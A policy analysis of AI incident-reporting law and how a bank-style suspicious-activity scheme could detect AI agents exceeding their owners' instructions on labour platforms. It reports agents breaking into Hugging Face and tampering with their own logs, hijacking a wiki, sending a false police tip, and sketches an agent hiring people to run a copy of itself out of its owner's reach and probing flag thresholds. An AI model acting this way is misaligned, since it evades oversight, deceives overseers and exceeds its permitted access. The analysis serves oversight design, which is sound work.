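In an incident report, an AI developer describes a failure or dangerous event involving its own system. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act already requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

OpenAI has also signed an EU code of practice with firmer deadlines. Once the company becomes aware of an incident, it has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. These reports go to the authorities, not the public.

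OpenAI sent the European Commission a report on the German wiki. The Commission confirmed this on 7 September but wouldn't say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether it was prompt. Since August, the Commission has been able to fine companies like OpenAI up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving it incomplete information.

It's less clear that the law required the report. The act defines a serious incident as a malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of a list of harms, according to the European Commission's draft guidance on a related duty (2025). Filling a dormant wiki with messages may not have led to any of them. But Euronews (2026) says companies have to report misalignment, in which an AI system doesn't do what people intended. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*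 argues that no deadline clearly applies when misalignment does no measurable harm.

A second dispute concerns unreleased models. According to TNW, the Article 55 duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, and the main model in the Hugging Face break-in was never for sale. Exempting unreleased models would be odd, since all the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened in testing or training, often with the usual safeguards switched off. The exemption would also cover only part of the Hugging Face case, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, took part too.

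California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

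*OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI watchdog the Midas Project, said the American transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover events like these. He is probably right about the wiki. The Hugging Face case is less clear, because METR and Redwood found that the agents had put a lot of work into tampering with the logs of their own actions. *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response* (Whitford, 2026) identifies the wider problem as serious incidents in testing that don't threaten an imminent catastrophe. California's attorney general is reportedly investigating the Hugging Face break-in anyway.

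SB 53 also requires the state to set up a way for the public to report critical safety incidents. This is probably the closest thing to a tip line for uncontrolled agents, but a wiki moderator dealing with spam would have had no reason to think the law applied.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a broader bill on 25 June, before any of these incidents became public. His AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days from discovery to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. Commerce would have 48 hours to pass the most serious reports on to congressional leaders, and would also decide which models and events the bill covers. The bill had not become law by early September, when Nolan wrote that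 no American legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. A separate draft bill in the House, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on AI development for three years, which could suspend SB 53.

### When does the clock start?

Moran's deadline would have made little difference to the first disclosures. OpenAI went public one day after it connected its agents to Hugging Face, and Anthropic did so six days after finding its first three cases. Most of the delay came before these discoveries, when nobody had noticed or understood what was happening. The wiki is the exception, since OpenAI apparently knew about it for weeks.

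When a report would have been due depends on what counts as discovery. If discovery came when an OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission in late May, the report would have been due in early June, more than a month before the break-in. If it came only when someone understood the danger, the report would have been due in late July. Banks have the same difficulty defining "initial detection".

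Short deadlines also make mistakes more likely. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, largely because Claude had written that it thought the targets were simulated. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased and reckless, and that the company shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. It might work better to require a short notice first and a full account later.

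### Reporting on yourself and reporting on a customer

Banks file suspicious activity reports about their customers, and they tend to file too many. An AI developer that files an incident report is describing its own failure and may face lawsuits, investigations and bad publicity, so it has good reason to report too little. The European Commission has tried to reassure companies that filing a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but that doesn't protect them from bad publicity.

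Both companies have promised to disclose more voluntarily. In September OpenAI said that within weeks it would publish a framework for reporting misalignment, and Anthropic said it was setting up a regular process with clear criteria for what it reports and when. These promises are useful for incidents that no law covers, but each company would choose its own criteria.

Developers also publish reports on misuse by their customers, which are closer to SARs. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, fraud and surveillance. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to the company. The company chose the published cases because they were notable or new, so they don't show how much misuse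 there is or what share of it the authorities hear about.

Most of these cases involve people using AI agents, not agents that nobody controls. In the cyberattacks, AI often did most of the work, but people still chose the targets. One suspected Russian espionage operation targeted more than 20 organisations and used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it. Anthropic could investigate because it could see how the operators were using Claude. But identifying an account doesn't always identify the person using it. In another case, an attacker used an AI access key stolen from a victim for about three weeks, so a report that named the account holder would have named the victim.

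## Can a government compel such reports?

American law mostly lets AI companies such as Anthropic decide when to tell the authorities about a customer. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts their access to customers' messages, but a company may look at them with the customer's consent, or to run and protect its service. It may also alert the authorities if it reasonably believes someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) points out that companies can therefore already report the most serious threats, but have no clear duty to do so.

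That analysis, written for the Institute for Law & AI, considers the bank secrecy rules and the law on reporting child sexual abuse material as models for a new reporting duty. It covers people who deliberately misuse AI, for example to design a deadly virus, not uncontrolled agents. The legal problem is much the same, though, because a report about a suspected uncontrolled agent would usually name the person whose account the agent used.

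The main obstacle in the United States is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and generally requires the police to get a warrant first. It protects people, and most of a platform's reports would probably concern people and their lawful agents. An agent acting for nobody presumably has no privacy to invade, but the platform wouldn't know whether an agent was acting for someone when it filed the report.

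### Why courts let banks report

The Bank Secrecy Act faced constitutional challenges almost immediately. The plaintiffs mainly argued that a bank keeping records on the government's orders acts as the government's agent, and so seizes its customers' papers. A three-judge court let the record-keeping rules stand but found that the reports on domestic transactions violated the Fourth Amendment. In California Bankers Association v. Shultz (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the act. De Mello Barreto picks out three reasons: the government needed legal process, such as a subpoena, to obtain the records; the rules covered specific kinds of transaction; and the records had a clear connection to law enforcement.

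Two years later, in United States v. Miller, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a bank customer has no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips. The court reasoned that he gives them to the bank voluntarily, its employees see them in the ordinary course of business, and he takes the risk that the bank will pass them on. This applied even though the law required the bank to keep the records. The reasoning is now called the third-party doctrine, and in 1979 the court extended it to the phone numbers a person dials. Under the doctrine, the landscaper can't object on Fourth Amendment grounds when his bank tells the government about his four deposits.

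Shultz alone is a weaker precedent for SARs than it looks, because the reports at issue in 1974 depended on fixed amounts, and the first general duty to report suspicion came 18 years later. SARs also lack the first of the three features, because the government gets them without a subpoena. The Cato Institute calls this warrantless surveillance and supports the approach of the Bank Privacy Reform Act, a bill that would change it. Under Miller, most of this objection fails legally, because a customer with no protected privacy in the records has little basis for challenging the report. Miller would support a reporting duty for AI in the same way only if the records resembled deposit slips.

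### Why a conversation with an AI may be different

Courts have given some digital records more protection than ordinary business records. In United States v. Warshak (2010), a federal appeals court found that emails held by a service provider deserve this because they are personal and confidential. In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Supreme Court extended protection to the location records that phone companies collect from their masts.

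De Mello Barreto applied three tests from Carpenter to conversations with AI. The first is how revealing the information is, and people tell chatbots things that one could only guess from location data. The second is how much of life the records cover, which is growing quickly as more people use AI. The third is whether the collection is automatic and hard to escape. This was the weakest part of the case for protection in March 2025, since a person chooses to type each question.

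The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) has since strengthened the privacy objection to compelled reports. Police investigating a credit union robbery had used a warrant to get Google's records of which phones were nearby. The government argued that the suspect had shared his location voluntarily because he had switched on the Google service that kept these records. The court disagreed, holding that people don't give up their privacy just by doing ordinary things on a phone. Typing a question to a chatbot is hard to distinguish from those ordinary things.

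The majority also cited emails, documents, photographs and calendars as examples of things people reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. A conversation with an AI seems closer to these than to a deposit slip. Police had asked for only about two hours of location data, but that did not help the government's case. By the same logic, a compelled report containing a single flagged exchange could still count as a search.

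None of this is settled for AI, because the Chatrie ruling covers only location records. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) explains that Miller is still good law. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, notes that Pennsylvania's highest court had held before Chatrie that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. Questions to a chatbot are often similar to those searches, but longer.

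Even if courts protect these conversations, investigators could still get them with a warrant. But a warrant requires probable cause, and a suspicion report is meant to alert the government before anyone has that much evidence.

### Is a job posting more like a bank record or a private letter?

It depends which part of the job the report describes. The comparisons below are inferences from the rulings, not settled law.

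| Record | Who normally sees it | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Public job listing | Anyone | A notice in a shop window |
| Name, payment card and hours on a cloud bill | The provider's staff | A deposit slip |
| Times of logins and posts | The platform | Dialled phone numbers |
| Private messages between client and worker | The client and the worker | Email |
| Files on a rented server | The customer | Documents stored with Google |
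| The owner's instructions to an agent | The owner and the company running the model | Email, or perhaps a web search |

A government could probably require reports based on the first three, though the cloud bill is the least certain. In his dissent in Chatrie, Justice Samuel Alito warned that the majority's reasoning might eventually protect a person's Amazon purchases or Venmo payments, and a cloud bill isn't very different from either. But according to WilmerHale, he thought such records still fell squarely within the third-party doctrine.

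Private messages are easier for the worker to report than for the platform. A client who writes to a worker takes the risk that the worker will show the message to someone else, while the platform mostly carries the message, like an email provider.

The records a government can most easily compel are also the least informative. A cloud bill can't show whether the shop owner wanted the server her agent rented. Her instructions to the agent could, but their claim to privacy is among the strongest in the table.

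Partly to deal with this problem, de Mello Barreto suggests safeguards beyond those for bank records. Software would scan conversations only for predefined signs of catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build a biological weapon. Companies couldn't send the government other conversations in bulk, and would have to delete what they collected after a set period unless a warrant required them to keep it. Police couldn't use the monitoring to pursue lesser crimes, an independent board would check that it didn't expand, and users could sue over improper access. Most of these safeguards would work for uncontrolled agents too. The list of predefined signs, which limits the intrusion most, would not, because nobody has a reliable list of signs that an agent has exceeded its instructions.

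### A duty to report without a duty to search

The law on child sexual abuse material, 18 U.S.C. 2258A, avoids part of the constitutional problem. An online company that knows of such material on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit organisation that passes reports to the police. A company that knowingly and wilfully fails to report faces financial penalties (U.S. District Court, 2019). But the statute explicitly exempts companies from having to look for the material.

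The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. In the leading case, FedEx employees opened a package and federal agents then examined it again without a warrant. The Supreme Court allowed this because the agents learned nothing the employees hadn't already seen. If the government had made the employees open the package, they might have counted as government agents, and their search would then have needed the same justification as a police search.

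A man appealing convictions for child sex crimes argued that the online companies that investigated his accounts had acted for the government. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in *United States v. Carsten Rosenow* (2022). In a passage that de Mello Barreto quotes, the judges wrote that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching" and that companies were free not to search. Judge Susan Graber dissented in part. After examining the companies' user agreements, she concluded that one had become a government agent, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Wrestles with Factors that Make an Electronic Service Provider*. The Ninth Circuit (2023) later applied the majority's distinction to Microsoft, which had to report a customer but didn't have to search for the file at issue or include it in the report.

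A similar law could require companies to report uncontrolled agents that they happen to discover. But the duty to report abuse material begins only when a company has actual knowledge of it, and a duty with that condition would seldom apply to agents. An employee can usually recognise an illegal image by looking at it, whereas a company looking at a rented server seldom knows that an agent is uncontrolled until it has asked the owner.

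### The reward for not looking

A company that has to report only what it finds can avoid reporting by not looking. De Mello Barreto gives the example of Meta, which reports abuse material it finds on public Facebook pages but can't detect it on WhatsApp, where encryption keeps the company from reading messages. AI companies could do something similar by running models on customers' own devices. Some companies are also working on homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it. A labour platform could just cut the staff who review messages, which would be much cheaper.

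Banks must report what they have "reason to suspect". The government can probably impose that test on them because, under United States v. Miller, customers have no protected privacy in the records the bank would have to examine. Extending the same test to private messages or conversations with AI would come close to ordering a search. A legislature might therefore need two rules, one requiring companies to monitor bills and posting patterns, and another requiring them to report only what they actually know about the content of messages.

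De Mello Barreto also suggests requiring AI companies to keep certain records, which the government could get only through legal process. This would stop a company from deleting its logs to avoid trouble. It wouldn't help if, because of encryption, the company never had readable logs.

Some companies screen for abuse material without being forced to. The court order in the 2019 Google case describes the company's screening as serving its own business interests. Google sent NCMEC 547,875 reports in 2020, according to the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Johnson* (2026), about a fifth of the number of SARs that all American financial institutions filed in 2019. But being known for hosting abuse images would embarrass almost any business much more than having a paying customer whose agent orders strange but lawful errands.

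### Reports that nobody has read

The Johnson case also shows that a report may involve little human judgment. Google's staff or contractors identify abuse images and videos, and software turns each one into a digital fingerprint. When a customer uploads a file, the software checks it against the stored fingerprints and can detect both exact and altered copies. In October 2020 it flagged files in Stephen Johnson's account and sent NCMEC 19 reports on them, so the number of reports can overstate the number of suspects. Nobody at Google had viewed his files. NCMEC's computers added some research and forwarded everything, also without human input. In December a detective in Washington opened three or four of the roughly 220 files, and was apparently the first person to check whether the reports were right.

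Automatic filing takes the sender almost no effort and leaves the checking to the police. It is tolerable here because the software compares each file with material that a person has already identified. Uncontrolled agents leave nothing comparable to match against, so a platform that automatically reported every flag would probably send investigators mostly false alarms.

The police may also need a warrant before they can do the sorting. Five federal appeals courts have considered whether officers need one to open a file that software matched but no employee viewed. Two said they don't if the match is exact, and three said they do. The Ninth Circuit, one of the three, threw out a conviction on this ground in *United States v. Wilson* (2021). The D.C. Circuit left the question open in July 2026 and upheld Johnson's conviction for other reasons.

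A law on AI agents could require an employee to examine the relevant material before the company files a report. The police could then probably look at the same material without a warrant, as federal agents did with the FedEx package. The company would also bear more of the cost of its own false alarms, which would discourage it from reporting everything.

### Tumbler Ridge and the threshold for calling the police

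On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and finally herself, according to DW. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister why the company had not referred the account to law enforcement (O’Leary (2026)). An automated system flagged the account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered a referral. They saw no "credible and imminent planning", so the company only closed the account. The chats described gun violence, and staff debated whether to contact the Canadian authorities, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026). Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting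 Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by a law firm campaigning against the company, says that about a dozen employees were involved and that some of them wanted to contact the authorities.

OpenAI may well have applied its threshold correctly. The policy required an imminent risk of serious physical harm, and the attack was eight months away. The threshold resembles the emergency exception in American privacy law, which also depends on immediate danger. A company following such a rule won't report plans at an early stage, when the police would have the most time to intervene. But without the rule, it would also report people who write violent fiction or say things in anger. According to Edelson, OpenAI told a newspaper that frequent referrals could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced. A bank deciding when to file faces a similar trade-off, but its mistakes rarely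 lead to police visits or deaths.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. O'Leary wrote that the criteria now allow for users who pose a risk without mentioning a target, a method or a time, and that the company would refer the same account today. But it's easy to design criteria that catch a known case. O'Leary didn't say in the letter how many other accounts the company would refer to the police under the new criteria, so outsiders can't judge whether the threshold is now too low.

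The ban didn't keep the shooter off ChatGPT either. OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account only after her name became public. De Mello Barreto argues for central reporting because users banned by one AI company can move to another. This case supports that argument, since the shooter didn't even need to change companies.

A threshold of imminent physical harm would be far too high for uncontrolled agents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and those that took over the German wiki don't appear to have put anyone in physical danger, so a company using OpenAI's old threshold wouldn't have reported either incident.

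### What Canada has done since

In June 2026 the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, which mainly concerns children's use of social media but also covers AI chatbots. The bill would require chatbot companies to have crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to paNOW's *Ottawa moves to bar kids under 16 from social media, regulate* (2026). It would also prohibit chatbots from posing as humans (DLA Piper, 2026). If that rule covered agents, it could help a worker find out that an AI was hiring her.

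Bill C-34 doesn't require AI companies to report violent content to the police. British Columbia had asked for this requirement, and its attorney general, Niki Sharma, criticised the bill for leaving it out, according to Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). The bill also doesn't appear to require companies to search for harmful content, based on the summary in Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance*.

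The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy argues against relying on mandatory reports because companies would have to monitor and disclose private conversations on a scale that is in tension with Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, and because reports would come only when harm was already imminent. A lower reporting threshold would produce earlier reports, but it would worsen the Charter problem because companies would disclose more conversations.

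In September, after media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the shooter, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety that autumn. It wasn't clear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a new law, according to Karadeglija's *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). Sharma also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI* (2026). On 5 December, Bill C-34 was still in committee, with amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). OpenAI's looser criteria are still only a promise it made in a letter.

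## How would a scheme for AI-directed work have to differ from the banks' scheme?

Nobody appears to have published a design for reporting AI-directed tasks to a government, so most of the changes suggested below are inferred from the banks' experience. Any change that comes from a published proposal is attributed to its source.

### What would the reporter suspect?

A bank looks for signs of crime, but it is legal to hire someone through an AI agent or to work for one. A platform therefore can't report a task just because an AI posted it. It would have to suspect that the agent had exceeded what its owner allowed.

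The US government now has a definition close to this. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents. It describes a "control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that an action counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer, but not if an attacker directed it, for example by hiding instructions in a web page the agent reads.

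A developer can apply this definition because it has the agent's instructions and logs. A labour platform has neither, so a law for platforms would need a test they can carry out. For example, the platform could ask the account holder to confirm the task, and report it only if she denies it or doesn't answer.

This check could remove most false alarms. The screening test in the earlier example flagged 90 tasks from uncontrolled agents and 9,999 harmless ones. If 95 percent of the lawful clients confirmed their tasks and none of the uncontrolled agents' owners did, about 590 flags would remain, and the share that were correct would rise from 0.9 percent to 15 percent. The check fails if the agent reads its owner's email and answers for her, so the platform would need to reach her some other way, such as by phone.

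### A report without a suspect

A SAR normally names a person, but a report on an agent might contain only an account, an API key or a cryptocurrency wallet.

If the account belongs to a real person, she may be the victim. A form that listed her as its subject could bring her name up in police searches for years because of something her AI agent did without asking. The form should have separate fields for the account holder and the agent, and the database should delete the record if it turns out that she approved the task.

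If no real person is behind an account, a report on it is useful mainly when investigators can match it with another report. In that case, platforms should record whatever an agent is likely to reuse, such as its wallet, its login address and the exact wording of its requests.

### Reporters nobody inspects

Banks hold licences, and under the rule in the eCFR, FinCEN or agencies acting for it examine them for compliance. Freelancers have no licence or examiner, so the government would usually learn that one had failed to report only after something had gone wrong. This is another reason to prefer a tip line for them.

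A government could inspect platforms, though no agency does so for this purpose. Heim and colleagues complained in 2024 that rules for AI lacked practical means of checking compliance, such as randomised inspections. Such checks would be fairly easy on a labour platform, because inspectors could have their own agent post tasks that meet the reporting criteria and count how many the platform reports. Bank examiners can't easily do the same because they would have to imitate money launderers.

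The inspectors should post ordinary tasks as well. A platform that reported everything would catch every test task, but it would also report the photographer's job. If the fine depended on both missed test tasks and reports of ordinary ones, the platform would no longer gain by reporting everything, unlike the bank in Takáts's model when fines are too high.

### Minutes instead of weeks

A bank has 30 days to file a SAR. In that time, an agent posting a task every 30 seconds could post 86,400 tasks. A report filed at the deadline might also arrive just as OpenAI was deleting its abuse-detection logs. A scheme for agents would need a short first notice, filed within a day, that also required the companies involved to keep their records.

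FinCEN has a faster channel for stolen money, the Rapid Response Program, which works with foreign financial intelligence units to freeze payments before thieves can withdraw them. According to FinCEN, the program handled 392 referrals covering $362.6 million in fiscal 2025, and its partners froze half of that money. These cases begin with a victim who knows she has lost money. They show that speed helps once somebody has noticed a problem, but an AI agent's owner might not notice one for months.

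A labour platform can also delay a task. For example, it could hold a flagged listing for an hour while it tries to reach the account holder. The delay would matter little to most lawful clients, but it would be a problem for urgent jobs, such as calling a locksmith.

### An agent that learns the rules

Launderers also study the rules, which is why people split cash deposits, but an agent can learn the rules much faster. If a platform blocked any task above a secret limit between $1 and $10,000, an agent could find the limit to the nearest dollar in about 14 attempts by halving the range each time. It could then tell other agents, as OpenAI's agents did when they shared ways to cheat on the German wiki.

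The agent can learn what triggers a flag only if it sees a result. It learns nothing from a silent report, but a blocked task or a question to the owner may reveal the trigger. Secrecy therefore matters even more than it does for banks. A platform would have to choose between stopping a task and hiding its suspicion. It could make the triggers harder to work out by also checking some tasks at random.

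AI agents can file reports too. In July an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, according to Hoefer. Anthropic detected this in late September and notified the department in early October. A tip line about AI agents would be an obvious target for an agent trying to waste investigators' time, so its staff would need a way to check that a person had sent each tip, which is hard to do if tips are anonymous.

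### Who would receive the reports?

SARs mostly help investigators who already have a case, so reports about AI agents would need to go to a body that runs investigations and can demand records. No American agency appears to have a mandate to receive such reports from platforms or freelancers, but several do related work.

The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has so far focused its plans on reporting by AI developers and by victims of AI-powered attacks. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after the practice form it was supposed to fill in failed to load. The task force responded that AI companies must disclose such incidents. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, notes that the task force's statement specified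 no penalty or means of enforcement. The task force has put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the reporting process. On 12 November it also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

The American AI safety institute (CAISSI) belongs to NIST and helped write the October guidance. It tests models and does not investigate people or accounts, and it is poorly equipped to take on more. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it gets $10 million a year, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Former officials said the White House had recently asked the institute to report there informally. Britain's AISI has about eight times the budget, but it also specialises in testing. NIST's *Workshop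 on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, still lists information sharing and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

The October guidance also sets up channels for reporting incidents and near-misses to two security agencies, CISA and the NSA. Those agencies are a sensible choice for reports of an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but an agent that hires someone to rent a desk hasn't attacked a computer. Many people would also object to an intelligence agency collecting reports on freelancers' clients.

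California's Office of Emergency Services is the only one of these bodies that must accept reports from the public. The legal text on Counsel Stack says a report must include the reasons the event qualifies as a "critical safety incident", which a freelancer would struggle to give. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law's definition of catastrophic risk starts at fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage, and that it isn't clear what will follow from a report. The office must report to the legislature every year from 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and those reports may soon show whether anyone uses the channel.

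Police forces have cases to investigate and the powers to investigate them. The FBI is probably the best American choice when a task suggests a crime, with CAISI giving technical advice. In Britain, the National Crime Agency already combines a financial intelligence unit with its own investigators. But an agent that oversteps its instructions may break no law, which gives the police little reason to open a case. The platform itself would have to ask the owner about the task, and could suspend the account if she didn't answer.

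A body with enforcement powers may also discourage platforms from reporting. Hoefer warns that a candid report from a developer could help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what the company knew and when. A platform that admitted it had failed to notice an agent for three months would face the same risk. The office that receives reports therefore probably should not also inspect and fine platforms.

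### Five tasks on three platforms

Suppose the shop owner has given her agent a wallet with $1,200 of cryptocurrency for supplies. Without asking her, the agent decides to set up a second copy of itself somewhere she can't switch it off. It hires people for five tasks:

| Platform | Task | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | Buy a used computer with a powerful graphics card | $650 |
| A | Rent a desk in a shared office for three months | $400 |
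| B | Set up a computer at the desk for remote access | $80 |
| B | Connect the computer to a mobile network as a backup | $30 |
| C | Visit the desk next week and restart the computer if it has frozen | $25 |

The listings on Platform A look like somebody starting a small business, those on Platform B like two routine technical jobs, and the one on Platform C like an errand. A person who read all five might wonder why a client who never appears needs a powerful computer that stays connected whatever happens. Even then, the client could be a programmer who wants a cheap server. The payments total $1,185, below the $2,000 at which American money services businesses must consider filing a SAR, so they might not trigger a report either.

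A central database could connect the tasks if each record included the wallet. But no platform has a reason to report any of them, so the database would have nothing to connect. If platforms had an independent 10 percent chance of reporting each of the five tasks, the chance of getting at least the two reports needed for a match would be about 8 percent. At 50 percent per task, it would be 81 percent, but platforms suspicious enough to report half of such tasks would also report a vast number of ordinary errands.

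The match also depends on the agent using one wallet, and new wallets cost almost nothing to create. An agent with five wallets would appear in the database as five unrelated clients. Many cryptocurrencies keep a public record of payments, so investigators might trace the money to a common source, but they would first need a reason to look.

The desk is harder to disguise. The last three tasks send people to the same address, so a database that recorded addresses could connect them however the agent paid. But clients often send an address privately after hiring someone, so the database might not include it. A shared office may also have hundreds of tenants, so matching by address could connect unrelated clients. Matching by wallet has the same problem, because a payment company may use one wallet for thousands of clients.

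### Comparing six designs

Each of these designs addresses a different weakness in the banks' scheme:

| Design | Weakness it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow triggers | Too many vague reports | Misses whatever isn't on the list |
| Threshold reports | Reporters have to guess what is suspicious | Many reports that nobody reads |
| Sharing between platforms | Each reporter sees only part of the activity | Spreads suspicion about innocent clients |
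| Feedback to reporters | Reporters don't learn which reports helped | Investigators' time |
| A fee or cap on reports | Reporting too much costs the reporter little | Discourages some useful reports |
| Requests from investigators | Few reports start a case | Somebody has to notice the first case |

Egan and Heim proposed a form of narrow trigger for cloud customers, the "high-risk" profile. FinCEN uses a similar trigger for cash in a few places. Morrison Foerster describes an order that makes money services businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico report cash transactions from $1,000 instead of $10,000. The order expires on 1 March 2027, and FinCEN narrowed it from whole counties to particular zip codes when reissuing it in September. A trigger for agents could be just as limited. It might cover only clients who pay a stranger to rent computing equipment and don't respond to a request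 for confirmation, and it could expire unless the reports proved useful. It could also require several warning signs at once. The Institute for Security and Technology's signs of lost control are too broad to use one at a time, but its second-highest warning level includes cases where three or more appear together.

Threshold reports remove the guesswork, and with it most of the reason for defensive filing. They could also put lawful-looking tasks into a database, which suspicion reports would seldom do. But a threshold of $1,000 per client on each platform would catch only the agent's $1,050 of spending on Platform A. The threshold would have to be $25, the median pay on RentAHuman, to include Platform C. At least half of RentAHuman's listings would then produce a report, and most of those reports would probably go unread, like the banks' currency reports.

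Platform A could share the wallet's details with Platforms B and C without involving the government. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud* explains how banks can do this under section 314(b). A bank may pass on an alert or a list of accounts with the same identifying details, even if it doesn't know of any link to the other bank's customers. It may not share the SAR itself. The Treasury Department adds internet addresses and surveillance footage to the examples of what banks may share.

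Platforms would need their own law, because section 314(b) covers only financial institutions and suspected crimes. The law would have to state clearly what it protects. Daniel Stipano, a former bank regulator, warns in American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* that no court has tested the banks' safe harbour and that judges may not accept FinCEN's view that it covers fraud. Sharing also makes mistakes more harmful to clients. If Platform A wrongly suspects the shop owner, she could lose her account on all three platforms without learning why.

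Banks have long asked for feedback on their reports. FinCEN provides some through FinCEN Exchange, a voluntary programme of meetings with banks and investigators. K2 Integrity lists greater openness about how the authorities use reports among the reforms missing from FinCEN's April 2026 proposal. Feedback could work better for AI agents than for laundering, because a laundering case can take years, while an agent's owner can often say within a day whether she approved a task. If the receiving body passed her answer back, the platform could learn which of its flags were right and adjust its screening. Publishing general results would be safer than publishing individual ones, which an agent could use to learn why it was flagged.

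Takáts proposed the fee for banks. A cap is simpler, since a platform allowed 50 reports a month would have to pick the 50 most worrying tasks. The platform would need protection from fines for the tasks it left out. An agent could also use up the cap by posting 50 strange but harmless tasks at the start of the month. A fee sets no limit that an agent could use up, but a small platform might decide that it couldn't afford to report. Neither should apply to freelancers, who already have too little reason to report.

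Requests from investigators, modeled on section 314(a), would involve far fewer people. FinCEN processed 8,786 section 314(a) requests from late 2002 to the end of March 2026, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Terrorism and money laundering aggregates published* (2026). American institutions file more SARs than that on an average day. If the person setting up the computer became suspicious and called a tip line, an investigator could send the wallet's details to every platform. Platforms A and C would then find the other three tasks without having to judge whether they looked suspicious.

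The banks' two-week deadline is much too long for an agent, so platforms would need to run the searches automatically within hours. The law would also need a standard of evidence that covered more than laundering and terrorism but still prevented investigators from searching for anyone they liked. Platforms would have to keep records of wallets, logins and addresses long enough to search them. Even then, investigators couldn't use a request to find an agent until somebody had noticed one of its tasks.
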